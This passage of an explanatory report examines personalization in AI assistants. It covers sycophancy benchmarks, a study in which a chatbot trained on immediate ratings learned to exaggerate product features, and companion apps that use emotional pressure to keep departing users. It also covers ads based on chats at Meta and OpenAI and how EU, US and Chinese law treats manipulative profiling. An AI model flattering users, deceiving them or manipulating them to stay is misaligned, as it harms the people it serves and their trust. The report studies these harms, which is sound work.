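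The profile also reduced the range of suggestions. Without a profile, GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the options the researchers considered useful to the person across repeated answers, compared with 34% when it had one. A shorter list can be easier to use, but the accountant might never hear about unpaid leave if the assistant assumed that an anxious person wouldn't want it.

The sycophancy scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

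| Model | No context | Memories only | Profile only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5 | 71.9 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 44.8 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 58.0 | 46.5 |

These scores probably overstate the harm. The judge, another language model, scored how far each answer had moved from a general answer toward the user's preferences. An answer can move in that direction for good reasons, and Wang and colleagues say such changes aren't always harmful. Human annotators agreed with the judge's sycophancy ratings about 85% of the time, but their agreement doesn't show that the answers would have left users worse off.

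When the researchers reversed the preference stated in a profile, 95% of the answers switched to the opposite side. They also tried 20 different profiles on questions that had produced sycophantic answers. For 58% of these questions, at least three-quarters of the profiles led to sycophantic answers, and for only 5.5% did a quarter or fewer do so. Both results would make sense if almost any profile makes a model side with the user and the stated preference determines which side that is. If so, what people say they want matters more than what kind of person they are, much as sharing a user's opinion increased trust more than sharing their personality did.

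Wang and colleagues also asked models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This removed most of the irrelevant references, raising Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 16 to 91 when it had both a profile and memories. It did less to reduce sycophancy, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose only from 0.4 to 21.

### Telling service from approval-seeking

An assistant that helps people and one that merely pleases them can get the same ratings, so telling them apart requires other tests.

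| Test | If the assistant serves the user | If it seeks approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about regret once the outcome is known | Satisfaction mostly holds up | Satisfaction falls |
| Ask questions with known answers, with and without the profile | Accuracy stays the same | Errors increase, especially toward what the user believes |
| Change one detail of the profile and repeat the request | The recommendation changes only if the detail bears on the decision | The recommendation follows the user's wishes or an irrelevant detail |
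| Compare results for different groups of users | Advice is sound for every group | Advice is worse for people who reward flattery |

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried the regret test on 200 people who shopped for imaginary products with one of two chatbots. The researchers had trained one chatbot on simulated ratings given right after a conversation, and the other on ratings given after a simulation of what happened next. Participants asked about a product's features, decided whether to buy it, and rated the chatbot. They then learned whether the product met their requirements, rated the chatbot again, and could return what they had bought.

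| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first rating would have considered the two chatbots equally good. The one trained on immediate ratings had learned to exaggerate, for instance by claiming that a television had a resolution it didn't have.

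Regret is harder to interpret for a decision like the accountant's. She might follow good advice and regret it because her new employer goes bankrupt, or follow bad advice and never learn what she missed. Randomly assigning many people to different assistants would average out differences in luck, but they still wouldn't know what they had missed. Accuracy tests avoid this problem but work only for the parts of a decision that have a correct answer, such as how long her savings will last.

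The profile-change test requires deciding in advance which details should matter. If the accountant had twelve months of savings instead of four, the advice probably should change. If her neuroticism score changed, the assistant might reasonably put the reassurance first, but it shouldn't give her a different estimate of her chances of finding work. If the assistant recommends quitting when she says she is leaning toward quitting, and staying when she says she is leaning toward staying, while every other fact is the same, it is probably just agreeing with her.

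The comparison between groups is the most likely to reveal the strategy in the invented example, where average approval barely moved. Evaluators would need to include realistic profiles of people who might be susceptible and examine the advice they receive separately. They also couldn't define the groups by personality alone, since the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to target people who liked red.

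## Companion apps and advertising in assistants

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but a company has more reason to keep a harmful behavior if it brings in money. Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, earn more from subscriptions, add-ons and ads when people keep using them. Meta and OpenAI now use conversations with their assistants to choose advertisements. In both cases, the company can profit from influencing its users even if it knows nothing about their personalities.

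### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in about 12% of conversations with the well-being app Flourish and 23% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, while the app can still send a reply.

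To see how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used such pressure. Most often, the chatbots that did so implied that the user was leaving too soon.

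De Freitas and colleagues think the difference reflects what the apps are designed for, since Flourish is built for well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation. But one exception is weak evidence, and the amount of pressure the other five apps used doesn't closely match their sources of revenue. Chai carried ads and used the least pressure of the five, while Replika, which isn't among the apps listed as carrying ads, used more than twice as much. The researchers also couldn't tell whether developers had written the pressure into the apps or it had emerged from training. Each test began with a new account or a fresh conversation, so the apps didn't need a saved profile to pressure users.

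The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange with a fictional app and rated their intention to stop using it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterward | Seconds spent afterward | Intention to quit (0–100) |
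|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Offers to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

The offer of "one more thing" kept people longest and didn't make readers more eager to quit. In another experiment with 1,160 people, it made them more curious but no happier to continue. It worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after 15. The needier and more forceful replies kept people chatting partly by annoying them into answering back. Among people who kept writing after any of the five tactics, about 75% repeated that they wanted to leave.

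Readers rated the "one more thing" tactic as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the tactic goes unnoticed, but readers may have noticed it and not minded enough to quit. The neutral reply in that experiment, "Okay. That's all for now", was also rather curt, which could have hidden a small backlash against the tactic.

The researchers' headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is relative to a baseline of almost none. If 12% of conversations include a farewell, 37% of the replies apply pressure, and the pressure adds about 40 seconds, the average conversation gets less than two seconds longer. That would hardly be worth a company's effort unless the people who stay also return more often, which the experiments didn't measure. The participants also said goodbye because they were instructed to, and people who actually need to leave might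 be harder to keep.

None of these experiments tested whether people with certain personalities are more susceptible. A companion app that had stored the accountant's worries could offer to tell her one more thing about her job, which would probably tempt her more than an unspecified secret.

### Four weeks of chatting with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, followed 981 people who were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic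 use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts a person's life.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely by the end of the study, but they also socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more problematic use. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, and lonely people may chat more. Adjusting for scores at the start makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier at the end.

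The randomized comparisons are less alarming, because the design that kept people talking longest wasn't clearly the worst for them. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and text users averaged 4.4, but voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. These differences were tiny (0.03 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale), and the advantages of voice faded with heavier use. Comparing people with equal time also leaves out any harm the voice did by keeping people talking longer.

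Some personal characteristics predicted worse outcomes. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoid their own emotions, were lonelier at the end than others who had started out equally lonely. People who had used companion apps before and people who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. Fang and colleagues present these links as exploratory. They measured trust only at the end, so dependence may have produced the trust.

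Attachment and emotional avoidance may overlap with neuroticism, but neither is a Big Five trait. Users' loneliness at the start was the best predictor of their loneliness at the end, with each extra point at the start predicting 0.88 more points four weeks later. A provider that wanted to protect vulnerable users would therefore do better to ask how they are feeling than to estimate their personality. If heavy use does cause the harm, an app that earns more the longer people use it makes the most money from the users it harms most.

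### Meta AI conversations and Facebook ads

Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 of that year it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalize the ads, posts and videos they see. In an example from Digital Watch's *Meta to use AI interactions for content and ad recommendations*, someone who chats about hiking might then see posts from hiking groups or ads for boots.

Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, reports that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers the AI's responses, the actions people ask it to take, and what other people tell it about a user, as well as what users type. If the accountant's sister asked Meta AI how to support the accountant through a resignation, Meta might learn about the job even though the accountant had never mentioned it.

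Users can't opt out of having their Meta AI chats used to personalize ads, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). They can block particular topics or advertisers. *Your Meta AI Chats Will Soon Influence the Ads You See* (2025) reports that Meta says it doesn't target ads using sensitive topics such as health, political views and sexual orientation. The 36 organizations that signed EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025) still asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop Meta from using chats for advertising.

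Meta was still using adults' conversations with Meta AI for ads in late 2026, according to a Japanese government working group that reviewed four large platforms (日本時事新聞, *Meta AIとの会話を広告に使用 総務省WG、大手4社の利用者情報の点検結果まとめる*, 2026).

*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a change that lets Meta AI personalize its answers using what other businesses tell Meta about a user's activity. Meta previously used this data to choose ads. The change was due to begin that July in the United States and several other countries. Users can turn the personalization off, but Meta still collects the data. If the accountant had browsed a recruiter's website, Meta AI's advice about quitting might reflect that. The announcement doesn't involve letting the recruiter pay for a favorable answer.

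### Ads below ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had used them and they were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The business is still small for a product of this size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts annualized ad revenue at $1 billion, less than a dollar for each of the company's more than 1 billion weekly users.

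OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* allows labeled ads below answers for adults on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, but not near conversations about health, mental health or politics. OpenAI says the ads run on systems separate from the chat model and don't influence its answers. Advertisers can't see people's chats or memories, and get only totals such as the number of clicks.

Ads in ChatGPT are based on the current conversation, even when personalization is off. When it is on, they may also be based on past chats, memory and how the user has responded to earlier ads. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask people to opt in before personalized ads begin.

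A separate setting excludes past chats and memory from ad selection, but some of their content may still be used. When personalized ads are on, OpenAI can select ads using the current conversation, "including personalized model responses". Suppose ChatGPT's memory includes the accountant's fear of a bad career move, and ChatGPT mentions it while answering her. The fear is then part of the current conversation, so the ad system might use it even if she has excluded her memory.

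OpenAI has also changed how it describes the ranking of ads. In its February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the most relevant ad comes first. Under the current rules, both relevance and advertisers' bids count, though OpenAI doesn't say how much weight bids get. The first version may only have been a simplification, but counting bids could put a less relevant ad first. Suppose 4% of people in the accountant's position would click on an ad for a free careers service that pays $0.50 a click, and 1% would click on an ad for a recruiter that pays $10. OpenAI would earn an average of 2 cents each time it showed the careers service's ad and 10 cents each time it showed the recruiter's.

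OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced in September 2026 that the company was testing Sponsored Agents, a newer format in which people can start a conversation with an advertiser's agent after clicking an ad. According to MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click*, such an agent can answer questions, recommend products and collect sales leads. Even if ChatGPT's own answer stays independent, the accountant's next conversation can be with a recruiter's agent. This format could have more influence than an ordinary ad, since conversation persuaded people more than written messages did in the largest political experiment described earlier.

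### Ads based on interests, and the missing trait scores

The company documents describe conversation topics, interests and memories, not personality traits. A trait such as the accountant's neuroticism would affect her across many decisions, unlike an interest in changing jobs, which concerns what she might want now. According to Search Engine Land, ChatGPT's ad settings store interests inferred from how people respond to ads. No public evidence shows that Meta, OpenAI or the companion apps use personality scores to choose ads or write answers.

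Ad systems may not need personality scores to target people by personality. Most ChatGPT ad campaigns now pay per click or use what OpenAI calls outcome-optimized bidding, which steers ads toward people likely to do what the advertiser wants, such as buy something. A system trained on past purchases could learn that people who write anxiously buy more career coaching, and show them more ads for it. It would then be targeting anxious people without a neuroticism score or label, much as the model in the simulated-user experiment learned to target people who liked red.

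The public doesn't know whether this happens in ChatGPT, but outsiders could check by asking the same career question many times from fresh accounts, sometimes in calm wording and sometimes in anxious wording, and comparing the ads. They could also compare answers from accounts with and without ads to test OpenAI's claim that advertising doesn't affect the answers.

### Anthropic's refusal to carry ads

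Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says that the company's assistant, Claude, will carry no ads and that advertisers won't influence its answers. It gives the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while ads would add an incentive to sell the user something. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company a reason to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one.

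The policy still held in October 2026, when *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) found no advertising model in the filing. Anthropic says it may reconsider the policy, and promises only to explain its reasons if it does.

Anthropic gains from the contrast with its competitors, and subscriptions create their own incentives. Replika also sells subscriptions, and its chatbot pressured departing users in 31% of the tests. Under a flat fee, each extra minute of use costs the provider money, but the provider still wants the customer to renew. A company that refuses ads must also find another way to pay for free users. OpenAI says that ads help fund wider access to ChatGPT, and it lets people on the Free plan avoid them by accepting lower usage limits. The accountant might reasonably prefer seeing a recruiter's ad to running out of messages while she plans her budget.

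### When satisfied users are worse off

Providers argue that personalization is profitable only if people find it useful, because users who get irrelevant ads or self-serving advice can ignore them or leave, and a company that depends on trust would lose far more than it gained from one sale. OpenAI also says it doesn't optimize for time spent. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of trust and that users rarely dismissed them.

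Competition protects people when they can see what they are getting. If the accountant asks for jobs near her home and the assistant lists jobs in another country, she will notice and complain. Readers of the companion-app exchanges said they would quit over the clingy and threatening replies, so competition should discourage those. It offers little protection against the "one more thing" reply, which kept people talking without adding enjoyment or making them want to quit.

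Advice can be harder to judge than a conversation. In the shopping experiment in the previous section, participants rated the two chatbots equally highly until they learned how their purchases had turned out, even though one chatbot left far more people with regrets. A low dismissal rate for ads has the same weakness as those early ratings, because it is measured before anyone knows whether the purchase was a good one.

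The accountant might click on a recruiter's ad, like the recruiter, accept an offer and give the experience five stars. If a better job was available through a service that had bid less for the ad, she would never find out, and OpenAI's trust measures wouldn't change. To detect a loss like hers, a company could withhold personalized ads from a random group of job seekers and, a year later, compare their pay and job satisfaction with those of job seekers who saw the ads.

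## Laws on profiling and manipulation

No single law covers personality profiling by AI assistants, so a company has to check each use of a profile against several laws. Suppose the accountant pays €15 a month for a career assistant. At sign-up, it asks her the ten questions of the BFI-10 and then adjusts its tone to her scores. It also infers other traits from her chats. When she tries to cancel, it uses the profile to write a message aimed at her worries: "You have four months of savings. Do you really want to face a job search alone?" It sends calmer customers a plain discount offer instead.

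In the EU, the first three steps are legal if the company is open about them and has a legal ground for them. The last step is probably illegal, mainly under consumer and data protection law. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only where significant harm is likely.

| Step | What EU law allows | What needs notice or consent | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten questions at sign-up | Asking and scoring them | Notice always; consent is the safest ground | Reusing the answers for an incompatible purpose |
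| Adjusting the tone | Ordinary tailoring, such as reassurance | The same notice and ground must cover it | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm |
| Inferring traits from chats | Inferring ordinary traits | Notice; usually explicit consent for health, politics and other sensitive matters | Sensitive inferences without explicit consent or another exception |
| Discouraging cancellation | An honest offer to stay | A separate legal ground, in practice consent, for using traits here | Undue pressure or obstruction, even without significant harm |

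### Profiling under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, interests, reliability or behavior. These are only examples, so the definition covers personality even though it isn't listed. The assistant therefore profiles the accountant as soon as it turns her ten answers into a neuroticism score.

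Profiling is legal if the company has one of six grounds, three of which could apply here. The company might argue that it needs the score to fulfill its contract with her. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that personalization must be objectively indispensable to the contract. An assistant can discuss a resignation without a neuroticism score. The company might instead claim a legitimate interest, which it would have to weigh against her interests and rights. This could justify a small change of tone, but it is a risky basis for a growing file on someone's character.

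That leaves consent, which must be informed, specific, freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. The sign-up form should let her skip the questions and still get a working assistant. Her consent would cover only the purposes the company described. If it told her the answers would set the assistant's tone, it couldn't use them to stop her from leaving.

She also has a right to a copy of her data, which includes the inferred scores, since the Court of Justice held in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. She can ask the company to correct or delete them, though it is hard to prove that a neuroticism score is wrong. The right to a copy is less useful if the assistant never stores a score. A model that adapts to anxious phrasing within a conversation may still be profiling her, but the company could give her only the chat.

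If the company relies on legitimate interests, the user can object, and the company must stop using her profile unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Her right to object to direct marketing has no such exception. A message urging her to renew arguably counts as direct marketing, so one objection should end the use of her profile for such messages.

Stricter rules apply to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives automated recruitment as an example. Choosing a reassuring opening doesn't qualify, but the rules would apply if the company sold neuroticism scores to a recruiter who automatically rejected anxious applicants. The company couldn't escape them by leaving the rejection to the recruiter, because the Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about credit scores that producing a score can itself be the decision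 if someone else relies on it heavily.

### When an inference becomes sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain categories of data, including data revealing health, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent to process such data, unless another exception applies. Personality traits are not one of these categories.

An inference can still fall under the rule. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner was covered because it could indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation. In the Meta case, it added that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct. So if the assistant writes "User probably has an anxiety disorder", the note is health data even if the accountant has no such disorder.

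A neuroticism score of 4.25 is harder to classify. It indicates a higher chance of an anxiety disorder but doesn't establish that the person has one, and if every such correlation counted, much ordinary data would become health data. How the company uses the score probably matters. The company treats it as a trait when picking a tone, but as a health indicator when looking for customers who may be depressed.

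The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have meant that data isn't necessarily personal even if someone could use it to identify a person. A partner that received trait scores without names might then have argued that the GDPR didn't apply to it. National governments rejected the change in their October 2026 position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament settles its own position. The GDPR's existing text therefore still applies.

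### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2, 2025. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on July 27, 2026, and left those bans in place. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems and added new prohibitions. The prohibitions on "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material have applied since December 2. The Slovenian regulator's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* makes clear that the amendment didn't delay the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI. But that notice doesn't have to mention a personality profile.

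Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it uses a forbidden technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behavior, and the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain each element. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law.

The ban applies only to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The guidelines describe manipulative techniques as ones that undermine free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. One example is a highly persuasive message tailored to personal data. The cancellation message probably counts as manipulative. It resembles another of the Commission's examples, in which a system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them expensive products when they are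 most likely to buy.

Manipulation can be illegal even if no one intended it, such as when a system learns it from training data or from feedback that rewards it. The law would therefore cover a real product that behaved like the model Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings. Merely incidental manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken suitable precautions against likely harm. A provider that discloses the influence can still break the law, because the ban also protects people who notice an influence but can't resist it. In this respect, the law is broader than the definition of manipulation as hidden influence.

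The second element requires a substantial loss of the ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made. Suppose an ordinary message persuades 20 of every 100 departing customers to stay, and a tailored one persuades 24. Nobody can identify the four who stayed because of the tailoring, but a regulator wouldn't have to, because it is enough that the technique is likely to have this effect. The regulator would still have to show that those four customers' ability to make an informed decision was substantially impaired, and that they weren't just persuaded. Regulators normally consider an average member of the targeted group, but the guidelines let them consider a particular individual when the manipulation is highly personalized.

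The cancellation message probably fails the third element. If it keeps the accountant subscribed for three months, she loses €45. The guidelines tell regulators to consider how severe, lasting and widespread the harm is, and how vulnerable the affected people are. If a million customers each lose €45, the total is €45 million, but the guidelines also require the effect on each individual to be significant. The result would be different if the assistant frightened her into turning down a good job, or made her so dependent on it that her health suffered.

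Fines for violations can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The guidelines say regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. They also call for a comprehensive assessment of harm because the law aims for a high level of protection, so a company and a regulator could each cite the guidelines in support of their position.

*Chapter II*, a guide to the bans, points out that consent can't make a prohibited practice lawful. But the Commission also treats consent as a sign that an influence is persuasion in the first place. For instance, people may knowingly choose a language course that uses subliminal techniques. The accountant could similarly agree to an assistant that pushes her to send applications. A line in the terms of service about "personalized retention" would be much weaker evidence that she knew what would happen.

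### Is a personality trait a vulnerability?

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". It also requires a material distortion of behavior and significant harm, but not an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision. The ban would be easier to apply to the assistant if neuroticism counted as such a vulnerability.

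The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities almost certainly doesn't cover a tendency to worry. Under the Commission's guidelines, a vulnerability can be cognitive or emotional, but it must result from a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. A "specific" situation means membership of a social or economic group, not a unique individual characteristic. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same is true of worry.

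The wording of the next ban, Article 5(1)(c) on social scoring, supports this reading. It expressly covers scores based on "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics", so the lawmakers could have included personality in the list of vulnerabilities but did not.

The social scoring ban doesn't require significant harm, so it might apply to the assistant. It covers systems that evaluate people over time and then treat them unfavorably in an unrelated context or without justification. The company infers traits from career advice and uses them in a subscription dispute, where calm customers get a discount and anxious ones get a warning. A lawyer could call this unfavorable treatment. But the career advice and the dispute are part of the same service, and it would be hard to argue that missing a discount is like the exclusion from society that the ban mainly aims to prevent.

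Article 5(1)(b) does protect some anxious people. A lasting anxiety disorder can be a disability, and the guidelines say that temporary unemployment can be a specific economic situation. If the accountant quits without another job, she may therefore gain protection, though her personality hasn't changed. A company that targets high neuroticism scores will also reach many people with anxiety disorders. The guidelines say that targeting a close proxy for a protected group can count as exploiting that group, but they discuss this for economic situations, and neuroticism is a fairly loose proxy for a disorder.

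Exploiting a trait can still break Article 5(1)(a), which isn't limited to particular groups. The company would be liable for using a manipulative technique on an anxious person if the harm was significant.

### Discouraging a cancellation

Consumer law is a greater problem for the company. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers decisions to keep a product or exercise a contractual right, so it applies to cancellations. It forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, even if they don't cause significant harm. To judge whether a practice is aggressive, regulators consider if the trader exploited a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the customer's judgment, or put up disproportionate barriers to ending the contract.

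Asking the accountant once whether she would like a discount is fine. Using her savings to frighten her is much harder to defend, even though the amount is accurate, and sending her through five such screens would be worse. A single sentence about a job search might not amount to undue pressure, so the outcome would depend on the whole exchange.

The directive also protects groups who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Credulity is closer to a personality trait than anything on the AI Act's list. Someone who scores very high on the BFI-2's trust facet might qualify as credulous, but a tendency to worry is not a form of credulity.

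On November 11, 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban all traders from designing online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The existing ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, and a private chatbot that doesn't publish its users' content is probably not one. The proposal would also replace "infirmity" with "disability" in the vulnerability test and add serious misfortunes or circumstances, but being anxious by nature would still not clearly qualify.

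Another provision would restrict personalized prices likely to cause harm when the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. It might not stop the company from reserving its discount for calm customers, because anxious ones may not count as vulnerable. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the proposal protects people well enough from personalized pricing and AI agents. Parliament and the member states could still change the proposal, and its rules would apply only a year after the act came into force.

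### Personality in advertisements

If the company starts selling ads, EU law doesn't forbid targeting them by personality. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from targeting ads by profiling minors or by using specially protected data, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend these limits to other traders. A neuroticism score would fall outside these limits as long as it didn't reveal a health condition, though the company would still need a legal basis under the GDPR.

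The Commission's preferred option at the impact assessment stage included a more general ban on personalized ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal leaves this out.

Political ads have had stricter rules since October 2025. Anyone targeting them online must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained explicit consent. They can't use profiling based on specially protected data or target people at least a year below voting age. The ad must also disclose the targeting and any use of AI to do it. Cambridge Analytica's method would fail the first requirement, because the company got most people's data through their friends.

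The accountant's ten answers could meet that requirement if she explicitly agreed to political targeting. Traits inferred from her chats are less certain to meet it, since the company worked them out instead of collecting them from her. An openness score could also become specially protected data if the company used it to guess her politics.

### American consumer and chatbot law

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 2019 orders against Cambridge Analytica, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan and the firm's former chief executive, Alexander Nix, were based on the false promise made to people who took the survey. The commission did not find that personality profiling was illegal in itself. If the invented company says it uses the ten answers only for tone, using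 them to discourage cancellations would be deceptive in much the same way.

The orders also required deleting the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. A similar order could force the company to delete its trait-inference model as well as its customer profiles, which might be a stronger deterrent than a fine.

If the company discloses the practice, the FTC would have to show that it is unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Under the commission's 1980 policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a loss of $45 each for a million people could count. Emotional distress alone ordinarily doesn't count. The American test therefore suits small financial losses better than the AI Act does, but suits psychological harm less well.

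Federal law separately requires online subscriptions to have a simple way to stop recurring charges. California goes further by allowing a business to show a retention offer during an online cancellation only if it also displays a prominent button that lets the customer cancel directly. The accountant could still see the anxious message, but could cancel without responding to it.

California's privacy law addresses personality more explicitly than most. It defines personal information to include inferences used to create a profile of someone's "psychological trends, predispositions, behavior, attitudes". Customers of companies large enough to fall under the law can ask to see these inferences and opt out of their sale.

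Two newer state laws regulate companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, covers systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. The career assistant already remembers the accountant and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. If it began asking her each morning how she felt about her manager, the law would probably apply. The company would then have to maintain a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind her, at the start and every three hours of continued use, that she isn't talking to a human.

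California's law, in effect since January 2026, covers humanlike chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, with exemptions for uses such as customer service. Companies must have suicide-prevention procedures, disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and remind users they know are minors to take breaks. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Neither state's companion law requires a company to reveal a personality profile or forbids using one to keep customers.

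### China's rules on humanlike AI

China's measures on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover systems that simulate human personality, thinking and communication in ongoing emotional interactions. The measures forbid content that could trigger extreme emotions in minors or encourage unsafe behavior. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that providers are liable for violations.

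The measures exempt ordinary customer service and question-and-answer tools, according to Just Security. As in New York, whether the career assistant is covered would depend on how much of a relationship it tries to build. A plain tool that adjusted its tone based on ten answers would probably be exempt despite holding a personality profile, while a companion would be covered even without one.

A tool that the measures don't cover still has to follow China's general privacy law. Under that law, companies that use automated decisions for marketing must offer people an option that isn't based on their personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. If the retention message counts as marketing, the accountant could insist on the version everyone else gets.

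### Should the AI Act's harm threshold be lower?

Critics of the threshold worry about cases like the cancellation message, which can exploit a trait, work as intended and bring in €45 million without significantly harming any one customer. Psychological harm may build up slowly, and the Commission concedes that it is hard to measure. People who never learn what they lost also cannot report it.

Consumer law fills part of this gap, but only for commercial decisions. The harm threshold would matter much more if the assistant manipulated her into staying with her employer, ending a friendship or changing her vote, and nobody was selling anything. Even in commerce, enforcement can depend on people noticing what a company did. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to a digital rights group, objects that the new proposal still leaves too much of the work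 to users.

However, the forbidden techniques are so broad that useful products depend largely on the harm requirement to remain legal. The Commission's examples of permitted systems include a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, and security training that tricks employees with fake phishing emails. Both influence people without their full awareness. If any harm were enough for a ban, the discomfort of giving up cigarettes might make the chatbot illegal. A developer might also stop a product from reassuring anxious users, because reassurance affects their decisions through an emotion and someone could later call that exploiting a weakness.

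Lowering the threshold for everything would therefore be crude. A narrower rule could forbid companies to use inferred traits to resist a choice the user has already made, such as cancelling, when the company gains from changing it. The accountant would still get the reassuring tone, but not the message about her savings. The rule would be easy to enforce against a company that puts a neuroticism score in the prompt, but much harder to enforce against one that trains a model on data about which customers stay, since there might be no trait score to find.

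## Experiments with warnings, visible profiles and consent

Much of the law on profiling relies on notices and consent, which protect the accountant only if knowing about a profile changes what she does. Two teams of psychologists have tested this with advertisements. One found that people can learn to spot an ad aimed at their personality, while the other found that warning people about such an ad barely reduces its appeal.

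### Spotting an ad written for you

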